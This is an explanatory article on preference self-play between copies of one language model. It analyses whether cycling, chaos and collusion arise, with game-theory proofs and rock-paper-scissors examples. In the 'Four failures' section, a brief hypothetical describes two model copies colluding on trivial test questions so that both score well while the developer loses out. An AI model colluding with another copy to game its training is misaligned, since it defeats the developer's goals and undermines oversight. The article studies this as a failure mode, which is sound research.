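# Does self-play between copies of one pretrained model avoid cycling, chaos and collusion?

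## What is preference self-play, and what can go wrong in it?

Preference self-play trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model answers one prompt several times, a judge (a person or, more often, another model) picks the better of two answers, and an update makes answers like the winner more likely. Researchers describe this as a game between two copies of the model, in which each copy scores when the judge prefers its answer. Most of the theory and most of the concerns about what can go wrong come from the mathematics of learning in games.

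A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Developers then change its behaviour with further training, and preference self-play is part of this later stage. It rarely starts from the raw pretrained model. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), for instance, it usually starts from a model that has already had some training on example answers. Given a prompt, such a model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. Those probabilities are its policy, written π, which training changes.

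Developers usually train on human judgments by collecting comparisons between pairs of answers, fitting a reward model that gives each answer a score, and training the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) compare these scores to chess ratings in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores put answers in a single order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, even if people prefer C to A. Scores therefore can't represent preferences that run in a circle, which researchers call intransitive.

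Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences are contradictory. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of people, each indifferent between most answers but with one firm preference. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. When their preferences are pooled, answer 2 beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2, each with probability 2/3. If the group that prefers answer 2 to answer 1 is slightly smaller than the others, training on a reward model yields a policy that always gives answer 1. If that group is slightly larger, the policy always gives answer 2.

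Munos and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a learned preference function, which takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer to the second. Swapping the answers gives one minus that probability.

### The preference game

Write P(π₁ beats π₂) for the probability that an answer drawn from policy π₁ wins against an answer drawn from π₂, averaged over prompts. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, take this win rate, less a half, as one player's payoff:

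J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − 1/2

The opponent receives the negative of this, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since swapping the players changes nothing. A policy that meets itself gets exactly zero. (Subtracting the half is bookkeeping. It has no effect on which policies are good.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. A symmetric game of this kind always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, π*. Since π* draws with itself, and no opponent does better against π* than π* does, π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. Liu and colleagues make this 50% guarantee the goal of training. A model that always gives its single top-scoring answer lacks this guarantee if some other answer beats that one.

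Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and a convenient one to keep in mind throughout. Treat the three moves as three possible answers to one prompt, with a judge who always prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Paper | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |

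The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Any other policy can be exploited, and its exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1/2, because paper beats it every time. If a policy plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, paper is still the best reply, but it wins only 62.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, so the exploitability falls to 1/8.

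### How the players learn

Much of the theory rests on one learning rule, multiplicative weights. It multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the preference game, with a policy learning against itself, the rule is

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y beats πₜ)) / Zₜ

where y is an answer, t counts the rounds, η sets the size of the step and Zₜ does the rescaling. Take the policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, and set η to 1. Against that policy rock wins 50% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. After one update the probabilities are about 49.8%, 28.2% and 22.0%. Paper has gained, mostly from scissors.

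Because the rule only multiplies probabilities, an answer with probability zero stays at zero. The rule can therefore only reweight answers that the initial model could give, so Liu and colleagues restrict their game to those answers.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so practical methods can only approximate the rule. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model adds one more. An annotator model scores them all, and the procedure keeps only pairs whose scores differ by a wide margin, mixing in some pairs from earlier rounds. An update then raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, measured against the policy that began the round.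 Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. These were single runs, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, so part of the gain may reflect a bias toward answers like GPT-4o's own. The method is also not pure self-play, because it uses the teacher's answers.

Following a policy as it moves requires some measure of how far apart two policies are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

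KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium to the 50/25/25 policy is about 0.057. The divergence to the policy that always plays rock is infinite, because that policy gives zero probability to paper and scissors, which the equilibrium uses. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ. Theorists use the divergence to track how far a player is from equilibrium, and developers use it as a training penalty, called the KL penalty, to keep a model close to a reference model.

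Whether self-play has worked can also depend on which policy is measured. Training produces a sequence of policies, one per round, which the literature calls iterates. The last iterate is the policy at the end of training. The average iterate is the mixture of all of them, which amounts to picking a round at random and answering as the model would have answered then. The two can differ greatly. If a player spends a third of training on pure rock, a third on pure paper and a third on pure scissors, its average iterate is optimal, but at any point in training an opponent who knew its current policy could have beaten it every time. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, give a political example in which two competing parties look moderate on average while swinging between extremes.

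This matters because the convergence guarantee for multiplicative weights covers the average iterate, whereas developers deploy the last one or another single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Liu and colleagues point out that using the average would mean running all the saved models at once, and they knew of nobody who had done it. Tsai and colleagues explain that the proof for Direct Nash Optimization applies to an algorithm that returns the mixture, and does not cover the version people run, which returns one selected checkpoint.

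### What "copies of one model" can mean

Papers on self-play use phrases like "the same model" for three quite different arrangements.

When players share weights, one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plays both sides, so every update changes both players at once. Murphy gives the example of chess, where a program can play both White and Black with one policy if someone swaps the two sides' pieces in its input. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a single agent this way, having proved that a second agent is unnecessary. Players that share weights can still have different policies, however. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use one model both to write difficult instructions and to answer them, with a special prompt to switch it into the instruction-writing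 role.

With a shared start, the two players begin with the same parameters, but each gets its own updates. They start on what this literature would call the diagonal, the set of states in which both players have the same policy. They stay there only as long as their updates happen to match, and a different random sample of answers for each player is enough to separate them.

In the remaining arrangement, the current model plays against a frozen earlier checkpoint. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), the opponent is "the LLM from previous iteration", and the current model learns to tell that opponent's answers from human-written ones. The human answers always count as the winners, so this method is related to preference self-play but isn't a case of it. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a software toolkit, explains that the opponent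 stays fixed for a whole round and is then overwritten with the newly trained weights. The two players are therefore identical only at the start of each round. *SPACE* (2025) describes its players as "the same model, but equipped with different parameters", so "same" there doesn't mean identical weights. The opponents used by Munos and colleagues are even less like plain copies, because they blend the current policy with the initial one or average the parameters of past policies.

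A developer can use any of these arrangements with or without a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

### Four failures

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied players who learned from experience in randomly generated two-person games. Depending on the conditions, the players' strategies converged to fixed points, cycled or moved chaotically.

Cycling means the policies keep returning to strategies they played before. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mostly plays rock shifts to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and never settles.

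Spiralling away from equilibrium is worse, because the swings widen. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts out choosing each move about a third of the time ends up playing rock almost every time, and later paper almost every time, as the KL divergence from equilibrium grows. Cheung and Piliouras recount earlier proofs that two players using multiplicative weights spiral away like this in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every option.

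A system is chaotic when tiny differences at the start lead to different paths. Two training runs might differ only in the sixth decimal place of one probability and soon favour opposite moves. Cheung and Piliouras proved that multiplicative weights is chaotic even in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Their result is about each option's accumulated payoff, from which the rule computes its probabilities. They measure chaos by how long a small gap between two starting points takes to double. They use weather to distinguish chaos from instability. Weather that changes from day to day is unstable, but chaos also requires that a small disturbance now can alter what comes later.

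Collusion is a different kind of failure because the players' behavior may be stable. Both players gain while a third party loses. For example, a model that writes test questions and a copy that answers them could settle on trivial questions, so that both score highly but the developer doesn't get the better model they wanted. Collusion requires a game in which both players can gain by cooperating, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In Murphy's version, the payoffs are −1 each if both prisoners stay silent and −3 each if both betray, and the third party is the prosecutor.

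Some other problems in preference self-play have little to do with having two players. *S-SPPO* (2026) traces instability to judges that confidently prefer one of two answers that mean the same thing. This is mainly a fault in the judge, though a model compared with itself will presumably produce many such pairs.

### The question

Arguments for self-play often start from the bad reputation of adversarial training, in which two rival models learn against each other. Swamy and colleagues present their single-agent method as "eliminating the need for unstable adversarial training". Kuba and colleagues call training against a separate adversary "notoriously unstable" and instead have one model play both roles. This is intuitively appealing because a copy does not seem like much of a rival.

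*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) points out that a theorem covering almost all starting points can miss the case of two players who start out equal, because equal starts are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible starts. Copies of one model start out equal, so such theorems may not apply to them. This leaves open which of the four failures a common origin prevents, and how.

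## Why can one copy stand in for two players?

The standard way to find an equilibrium by learning is to train two learners against each other, which preference researchers call dueling. Swamy and colleagues suggest that dueling has seen little practical use because it is as unstable as adversarial training when the policies are neural networks, and because it requires keeping two large models in memory. They proved that under certain conditions the second learner is unnecessary because it duplicates the first.

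### The proof

Swamy and colleagues score a comparison from −1 when a loss is certain to +1 when a win is certain. This score is twice the payoff J defined earlier. The average score of policy p against policy q is s(p, q). Swapping the policies flips the sign, so s(p, q) = −s(q, p), which makes s antisymmetric.

Now let two learners play, with policies pₜ and qₜ in round t. After each round, a learner updates on the loss that each policy σ would have had against the opponent's current policy:

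first learner's loss for σ: −s(σ, qₜ)

second learner's loss for σ: s(pₜ, σ) = −s(σ, pₜ)

The equality in the second line follows from antisymmetry. If both learners start with the same policy, so that p₁ = q₁, their losses are the same function. Both then apply the same update rule to the same losses, which gives p₂ = q₂. By induction, their policies are equal in every round.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, two learners that both started at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors would make the same small shift toward paper. Calculating the second shift would be redundant, so a developer can delete the second learner and let the first play against its own current policy.

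The shortcut also relies on the fact that a symmetric zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this by swapping the players. If (p, q) is an equilibrium, so is (q, p). In a zero-sum game, combining the first player's strategy from one equilibrium with the second player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so (p, p) is one too.

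None of this depends on pretraining. The theoretical version of the algorithm starts from a uniform policy, and the equality argument would also hold for any other starting policy that both learners shared.

### What the theorem guarantees

A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single policy that would have done best over those rounds. Suppose a player loses 40 more games than it wins over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the best single policy, always playing paper, would have won 20 more than it lost. The player's regret is 60, or 0.2 per round. Reg(T) is an upper limit on the regret, and a learner is "no-regret" if Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret learner if its step size is suitable.

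The theorem of Swamy and colleagues is that when a no-regret learner plays against itself, the average of its policies,

p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_T) / T,

is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate equilibrium. This means that if both players use p̄, the most that each could gain by switching, added together, is at most 2Reg(T)/T. The two players are in the same position, so each can gain at most Reg(T)/T. In terms of win rates, no opponent beats p̄ more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/(2T) of the time.

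The factor of 2 comes from adding the regrets of the two imagined learners. Their actual losses cancel because in every round one learner's loss is the other's gain. The remaining sum is what the best fixed policies would have gained against all of the opponent's past policies. This equals T times what they would gain against the average of those policies, which is why the average appears in the theorem.

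For multiplicative weights with n possible answers, the paper's bound on the combined gain after T rounds works out to 8√(log n / T). In rock-paper-scissors, which has three moves, it takes about 44,000 rounds for this bound to guarantee that no opponent wins more than 51% of the time. The bound is a worst case, and training can go much faster. For example, if one answer beats every other by a clear margin, the combined gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

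### What keeps the players equal

The induction relies on antisymmetric payoffs, equal roles, a single update rule and identical data.

A judge model that favours whichever answer comes first breaks antisymmetry, but judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores it. Antisymmetry also fails when the players value the same outcome differently. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of an optimistic player and a pessimistic one, who treat uncertain results differently.

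Matching pennies shows why roles matter. Suppose both players show heads 70% of the time. The player who wins when the coins match should show heads more often, and the other player should show tails more often, so their strategies differ after the first update.

One copy can still stand in for both players in some games with unequal roles. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) analyses a game in which one player submits k answers, the other submits ℓ, and whoever submitted the best answer wins. If all the answers come from the same policy and ties go to a random winner, the first player wins with probability k/(k + ℓ), whatever that policy is. Making the same small change to both players' policies therefore doesn't change the payoff, so a small change that would help one player if made alone would help the other equally. Two learners that start with the same policy and follow the gradient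 (the direction of steepest improvement) will then keep matching policies, and one model is enough. Matching pennies lacks this property because its payoff depends on the policy the players share. The matching player's average payoff is 0 when both players show heads half the time and 1 when both always show heads. No language-model experiments have tested the result yet.

Both learners must use exactly the same update rule. If one takes larger steps than the other, they stop being identical in the first round.

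Identical data is the hardest condition to meet with two separate models. The basic proof assumes that each learner finds out how every possible answer would have done, whereas a real training run compares only a few sampled answers. Return to the two learners at 50%, 25% and 25%, and suppose that the first draws rock and the second draws paper. The first learner now has evidence that rock is bad, and the second has evidence that paper is good. With a standard correction for how likely each draw was, and a step size of 0.1, their policies become:

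| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Second learner | 44.5% | 33.2% | 22.3% |

After a single comparison, the two learners' strategies differ, so the induction no longer applies. Swamy and colleagues avoid this in their proof for sampled comparisons by giving both learners the same blend of the two estimates. If the update rule uses random numbers, both learners must also use the same ones.

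Two separately stored copies that train on different samples will drift apart, even in a perfectly symmetric game. Players that share one set of weights can't, because sampling noise changes the policy of both in the same way. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* treats symmetric self-play as a restriction to the diagonal, where both players have the same policy. This reduces a stability condition on two players to a condition on one.

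Sharing weights complicates training. A policy always draws with itself, so there is no score against itself to improve. The update has to treat the opponent as fixed, even though the opponent is the same network. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a language model on synthetic two-player games, does this by treating each seat in turn as the learner. GRPO, a popular training method, grades each output relative to the average of a group. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if the same output enters the group twice, once for each player, its two grades cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the game. A KL penalty, if used, would still pull the model toward its reference. Grading the two roles in separate groups avoids the problem.

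### What one copy saves

Current language models are so large that keeping one in memory instead of two saves a lot of space. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a language model on games such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker, uses a single shared policy partly for this reason and partly because the opponent then improves whenever the model does, so the difficulty adjusts automatically. A developer training two learners has to keep one from getting too far ahead, since a player that always loses or always wins gets little useful feedback. Using a single learner avoids this problem, at least when the roles are equal.

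The method is also simple to add to existing training code. In the practical version of Swamy and colleagues, an output's reward is its win rate against a queue of recent outputs, usually 10 to 100 of them, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on that reward. The queue can include outputs from earlier versions of the policy, so the opponent is not exactly the current policy. For language models, they propose comparing several answers to the same prompt instead.

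Their experiments support the method, but the baseline is training on a reward model, so they don't test the claim that two rival policies would have been less stable. That claim is based on the reputation of adversarial training in other settings. The tasks are simulated robots and small problems with a few discrete options. On problems with three options and circular preferences, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the reward-model baseline always ended up choosing a single option. This is good evidence against reward models when preferences are circular.

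### The average and the last policy

The theorem is about the average policy, p̄, and implies nothing about the last policy, p_T. The induction doesn't help, because it shows that one learner does exactly what two synchronised learners would have done, so it will never settle if they wouldn't have.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, point out that a large class of no-regret learners fails to converge in the last iterate, even in simple zero-sum games, and can cycle or behave chaotically. Swamy and colleagues found a large gap between the average and the latest policy when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with circular preferences over where it ended up. The ideal policy spreads its end points around a circle, but the robot matched this only on average, by "continuously sweeping out full circles" during training.

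Getting the last policy to converge takes a different learning rule, and Swamy and colleagues suggest an "optimistic" one. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights counts the most recent payoffs twice, as a guess at what the opponent will do next. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that in preference games its last policy converges to equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every answer some probability. After an initial phase, the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. The speed depends heavily on the game, and Cai and colleagues cite a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, likewise describes convergence of the last policy as requiring careful, conservative updates. In all of this work,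 the convergence comes from the learning rule, not from the players being copies of each other.

The best-known language-model methods also have the guarantee for the average. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* introduces SPPO, which approximates multiplicative weights. The paper proves that if every round's update is exact and the step size η is proportional to 1/√T, the mixture of the policies from all T rounds comes within a constant times 1/√T of equilibrium. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

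The actual runs lasted three rounds, with η set to 1,000 and win rates estimated from five sampled answers per prompt. The main results come from the single checkpoint produced in the third round. With η at 1,000, the exact rule would turn the 50/25/25 policy into one that almost always plays paper after one round. Training presumably stops well short of that, since each round is one pass over about 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate. If so, the update isn't exact and the theorem doesn't cover it.

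Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, rely on Swamy and colleagues for convergence and add a bound on how far each round's trained policy can be from the exact update. They expect these errors to add to the gap that the original theorem allows. The guarantee applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds, which they call "unrealistic" to deploy, so they too use a single checkpoint.

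The mixture is hard to use because language models are hard to average. Swamy and colleagues observe that, in principle, any mixture of policies collapses into one policy if you average the probability of each answer. This is simple arithmetic in a game with three moves, but a language model has no table of answer probabilities to average, and averaging the parameters of several networks doesn't generally average the probabilities they produce. A developer who wants the true average must either keep every checkpoint or train another model to imitate the mixture.

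An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping three checkpoints is manageable, but keeping one for each of the 44,000 rounds in the earlier calculation would take about 700 terabytes. Cai and colleagues make the last policy equal the average by playing the running average throughout training and working out from the results what the underlying learner would have experienced. This still requires computing the running average, so it has the same storage problem for a language model.

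Rosset and colleagues argue that practitioners don't need the average, because an exact update always produces a policy that wins at least half the time against its predecessor. They call this monotonic improvement. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the updated policy wins about 50.8% of the time against its predecessor, counting ties as half a win. But each improvement is only over the previous policy, and when preferences are circular, a series of such improvements can lead back to the original policy.

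## Do identical copies still cycle when preferences are circular?

Identical copies still cycle, at least under multiplicative weights, the learning rule that many preference self-play methods approximate. When answers beat each other in a circle, a policy that trains against itself cycles through them, and its oscillations grow at any fixed step size. Starting from the same model doesn't prevent this, because circular preferences cause cycling even when the players are identical. A shared start does rule out some chaos, but mainly in very small games.

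### Very small steps

The easiest case to analyse is continuous time, in which the step size of multiplicative weights shrinks toward zero and the policy moves smoothly. In a symmetric zero-sum game the rule then becomes

rate of change of π(y) = π(y) · u(y)

where u(y) is the payoff answer y would get against the current policy π. Winning answers gain probability and losing answers give it up. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe competing types in one population whose members meet at random. A population playing against itself is mathematically the same thing as one model in self-play.

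Boone and Piliouras worked out where this equation leads in every game of this kind. Suppose first that some equilibrium policy π* gives every answer some probability, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every answer must then do equally well against π*, since otherwise a player could gain by dropping the worse ones. So every policy draws with π*. The KL divergence from π* to the current policy changes at a rate equal to minus the payoff of π* against that policy. That payoff is zero, so the policy keeps moving but by this measure never gets closer to π* or farther from it.

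In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors keeps its divergence of 0.057 forever, and the probability of each move keeps swinging between about 19% and 50%.

Boone and Piliouras also proved that the policy keeps returning close to where it started. They describe each policy by the payoffs its answers have accumulated, and show that in these coordinates a set of starting policies keeps the same volume as it moves. Poincaré proved that if a system preserves volume and its paths stay bounded, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The paths stay bounded here because the KL divergence is constant. Constant volume also means that an equilibrium using every answer can't attract the policies around it, because a set of policies shrinking to a point would lose volume.

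With three answers, the paths are exactly periodic. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2026) extends this to four answers. If all four survive, every path that starts away from equilibrium with all four in use is a closed loop. These loops are stable only in a weak sense, since after a small disturbance the policy follows a neighbouring loop and does not return to the original one.

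Four answers rarely all survive, however. Write a₁₂ for the payoff of answer 1 against answer 2, and so on. Yin and colleagues show that all four survive only if some of them form a cycle and

a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0

A slight change in one of these payoffs usually breaks the equality, and then at least one answer dies out. Three answers in a circle are more robust because they always have an equilibrium that uses all three, with each answer's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Changing the margins moves the centre of the cycle but can't remove it. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (2018) constructs larger patterns of wins and losses in which every option also survives, whatever the size of the margins.

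Answers that no equilibrium uses die out in self-play, so when one answer beats all the others, self-play converges to it without cycling. But the answers that remain can still cycle if they beat each other in a circle. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, called Fork, which loses ten points to each of the other three. When all four moves start with equal probability, Fork disappears and the policy converges to equilibrium, because rock, paper and scissors stay equally likely throughout. When the starting probabilities are 3/16 for rock, 5/16 for paper and 1/4 each for scissors and Fork, Fork still disappears, but the policy ends up cycling among the other three. A pretrained model is presumably more like the second case, since nothing makes it give exactly balanced probabilities to answers that beat each other in a circle.

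### Steps of ordinary size

Real training takes steps of finite size, and then even the constant distance from equilibrium is lost. Let uₜ(y) be the payoff of answer y against the policy πₜ, with +1 for a certain win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a certain loss. The update rule and its rescaling constant Zₜ are as before, with uₜ(y) in place of the win probability. If π* is an equilibrium that uses every answer, then

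KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*‖πₜ) = Σ π*(y) · ln( πₜ(y) / πₜ₊₁(y) )

= ln Zₜ − η · Σ π*(y) · uₜ(y)

= ln Zₜ

The second line substitutes the update rule. The third holds because π* draws with every policy and so has zero payoff against πₜ.

We still need to show that ln Zₜ is never negative. Zₜ is the average of exp(η · uₜ(y)) over the answers the policy gives. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The policy's average payoff is its payoff against itself, which is zero, so Zₜ is at least exp(0) = 1 and ln Zₜ is at least 0. For a policy that uses every answer, ln Zₜ is zero only at an equilibrium. Everywhere else, each update moves the policy farther from equilibrium.

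The proof relies on the players being identical, which makes the average payoff zero in every round. Two separate players have the same problem, because their payoffs cancel each other and so the sum of their two divergences can't fall either.

With a fixed step size, the divergence grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, the policy would stay in a region where every answer keeps a minimum probability. In that region, away from equilibrium, ln Zₜ also has a minimum above zero, and adding at least that much every round would eventually push the divergence past any bound. The policy must therefore keep approaching the edge of the space, where some answers have almost no probability.

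Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and takes one step with η = 1. Against this policy, rock earns 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. The multiplied probabilities are 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195, which add up to Z = 1.0157. Dividing by Z gives 49.2% rock, 31.6% paper and 19.2% scissors. The divergence rises by ln Z, or 0.016, from 0.057 to 0.072. The payoffs are on a scale twice as wide as the win probabilities in the earlier version of the rule, so the step here is twice as large as the earlier one.

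Continuing for 14 updates takes the policy once around the circle. The last three rows of the table show the rounds in which paper, scissors and rock peak. The last two columns give the best possible opponent's win rate against the current policy and against the average of all policies so far, counting ties as half a win.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL divergence | Best opponent vs current | Best opponent vs average |
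|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.057 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 49.2% | 31.6% | 19.2% | 0.072 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 60.7% | 18.2% | 0.155 | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 0.403 | 82.6% | 57.1% |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 0.763 | 90.1% | 54.2% |

After one full cycle the policy favours rock again, but at 87% instead of 50%, and an opponent who always plays paper beats it 90% of the time. Over the same 14 updates the average policy improves to roughly 37% rock, 27% paper and 36% scissors, and no opponent beats it more than 54.2% of the time. A developer who released the last checkpoint would release a much worse policy than the initial one, even though the guarantee for the average policy holds throughout.

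Smaller steps slow the outward spiral. For small η, ln Zₜ is about η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs, so halving the step size cuts the outward movement per update to a quarter. Each lap then takes twice as many updates, so the outward movement per lap halves. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that no-regret versions of the rule usually shrink their steps over time, so they approach the continuous equation. If the steps shrink fast enough, the spiral stops widening, but the policy keeps cycling as it does in continuous time, so the last policy still doesn't converge.

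### Published algorithms on three answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether algorithms designed for language models behave the same way on a single artificial problem with three answers, a, b and c. The judge prefers b to a 90% of the time, c to b 90% and a to c 80%. In the only equilibrium, the probabilities are 4/11 for a, 3/11 for b and 4/11 for c. Every algorithm trained a single policy by self-play, starting from 20% a, 50% b and 30% c.

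Multiplicative weights used exact payoffs and moved away from the equilibrium, as it must according to the calculation above. The other algorithms learned from sampled comparisons, with enough per round to make noise unimportant.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of winning and losing answers, and assumes that a hidden score explains which answer wins. When Liu and colleagues ran it in repeated rounds, each with fresh comparisons, the policy jumped between extremes that each gave one answer almost every time. They argue that the policy settles on one answer in each round, then switches when the next round's comparisons reveal an answer that beats it, and that this continues indefinitely because every answer loses to another.

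A related method, IPO, doesn't assume a hidden score, so it can represent circular preferences. Repeated IPO still cycled, because exactly minimising its loss amounts to one step of multiplicative weights. SPPO, the self-play method described earlier, replaces the rescaling constant with a fixed guess, and it also followed nearly the same path as multiplicative weights.

Only two of the algorithms converged. INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization), which adds a KL penalty with a fixed reference policy, converged to a policy that was not the equilibrium and that some opponents beat more than half the time. COMAL, proposed by Liu and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty but updates the reference policy during training, and it reached the equilibrium.

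This experiment uses a policy made of three numbers instead of a language model. It is good evidence about the learning rules, because neither poor sampling nor a limited network can explain the cycling. It is weaker evidence about actual training runs, which often last only a few rounds. In the rock-paper-scissors example, three updates cover about a fifth of the first cycle, so a developer who stopped there would see the policy moving steadily from rock to paper.

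### What a shared start removes

Equal starts confine learning to a smaller space. A policy over three answers has two free numbers, since the third probability follows from the other two. Two separate players have four free numbers, while two players with identical policies have only two. In continuous time, a smooth path in a plane can't cross itself, so three-answer self-play from equal starts can cycle but can't be chaotic.

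Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos when two separate learners played a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives the first player ε and the second player −ε. Because this isn't the ordinary game, the result may be weaker evidence than it seems for the benefit of a shared start. They give the example of two broadcasters competing for one time slot, where the audience prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same kind of programme, the company with the better programmes gets the larger audience.

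When ε isn't zero, the game isn't symmetric, because a tie is good for one player and bad for the other. Two copies that started out equal would therefore separate at once. Sato and colleagues simulated the game with ε at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, using the same 25 pairs of starting policies each time. In all but one pair, the two players started from different policies. They measured the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small gap between two paths grows. Of the five starting points they list, three gave chaos at 0.25 and four at 0.5. In the most chaotic case, at 0.5, the gap doubled about every 11 units of time, which is roughly how long one small cycle around the equilibrium takes.

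At ε = 0, the ordinary symmetric game, the simulations showed no chaos. The paths wound regularly around the equilibrium without ever quite repeating, and the exponents were zero. So in plain rock-paper-scissors, a shared start simplifies the motion by making the path repeat exactly, but the motion wasn't chaotic with separate starts either.

The protection also disappears as the number of answers grows. With four answers, chaos is still ruled out in continuous time, because the results of Yin and colleagues allow only closed loops or the loss of at least one answer. With five, the diagonal has four dimensions, which Sato and colleagues identify as the minimum for the kind of chaos they found, but having enough dimensions doesn't prove that chaos occurs there.

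With nine options, chaos is possible even when both copies start out identical. Biggar and Shames make any two-player zero-sum game symmetric by having the players play it twice, swapping roles in between. Each option in the new game is a pair of moves, one for each role, so a game with three moves per player becomes a symmetric game with nine options. They proved that if the initial policy picks the two moves independently, self-play in the new game exactly reproduces how two separate players would learn in the original. When the uneven rock-paper-scissors of Sato and colleagues is made symmetric this way, a single policy playing only itself learns chaotically.

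A language model has far more than nine possible answers, so the argument from dimensions doesn't apply to it. The argument also doesn't apply to updates of finite size, which can jump across a path instead of running into it. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, found chaos in a single population with only two options, although their game wasn't zero-sum.

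### Cycles outside zero-sum games

A shared start can make a larger difference when the game isn't zero-sum. The classic example of learning that fails to converge is a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. A common version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past moves. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how the players spiral away from the only equilibrium and into a cycle of six pairs of moves. The time they spend on each pair grows geometrically with each cycle, so even their average play fails to converge.

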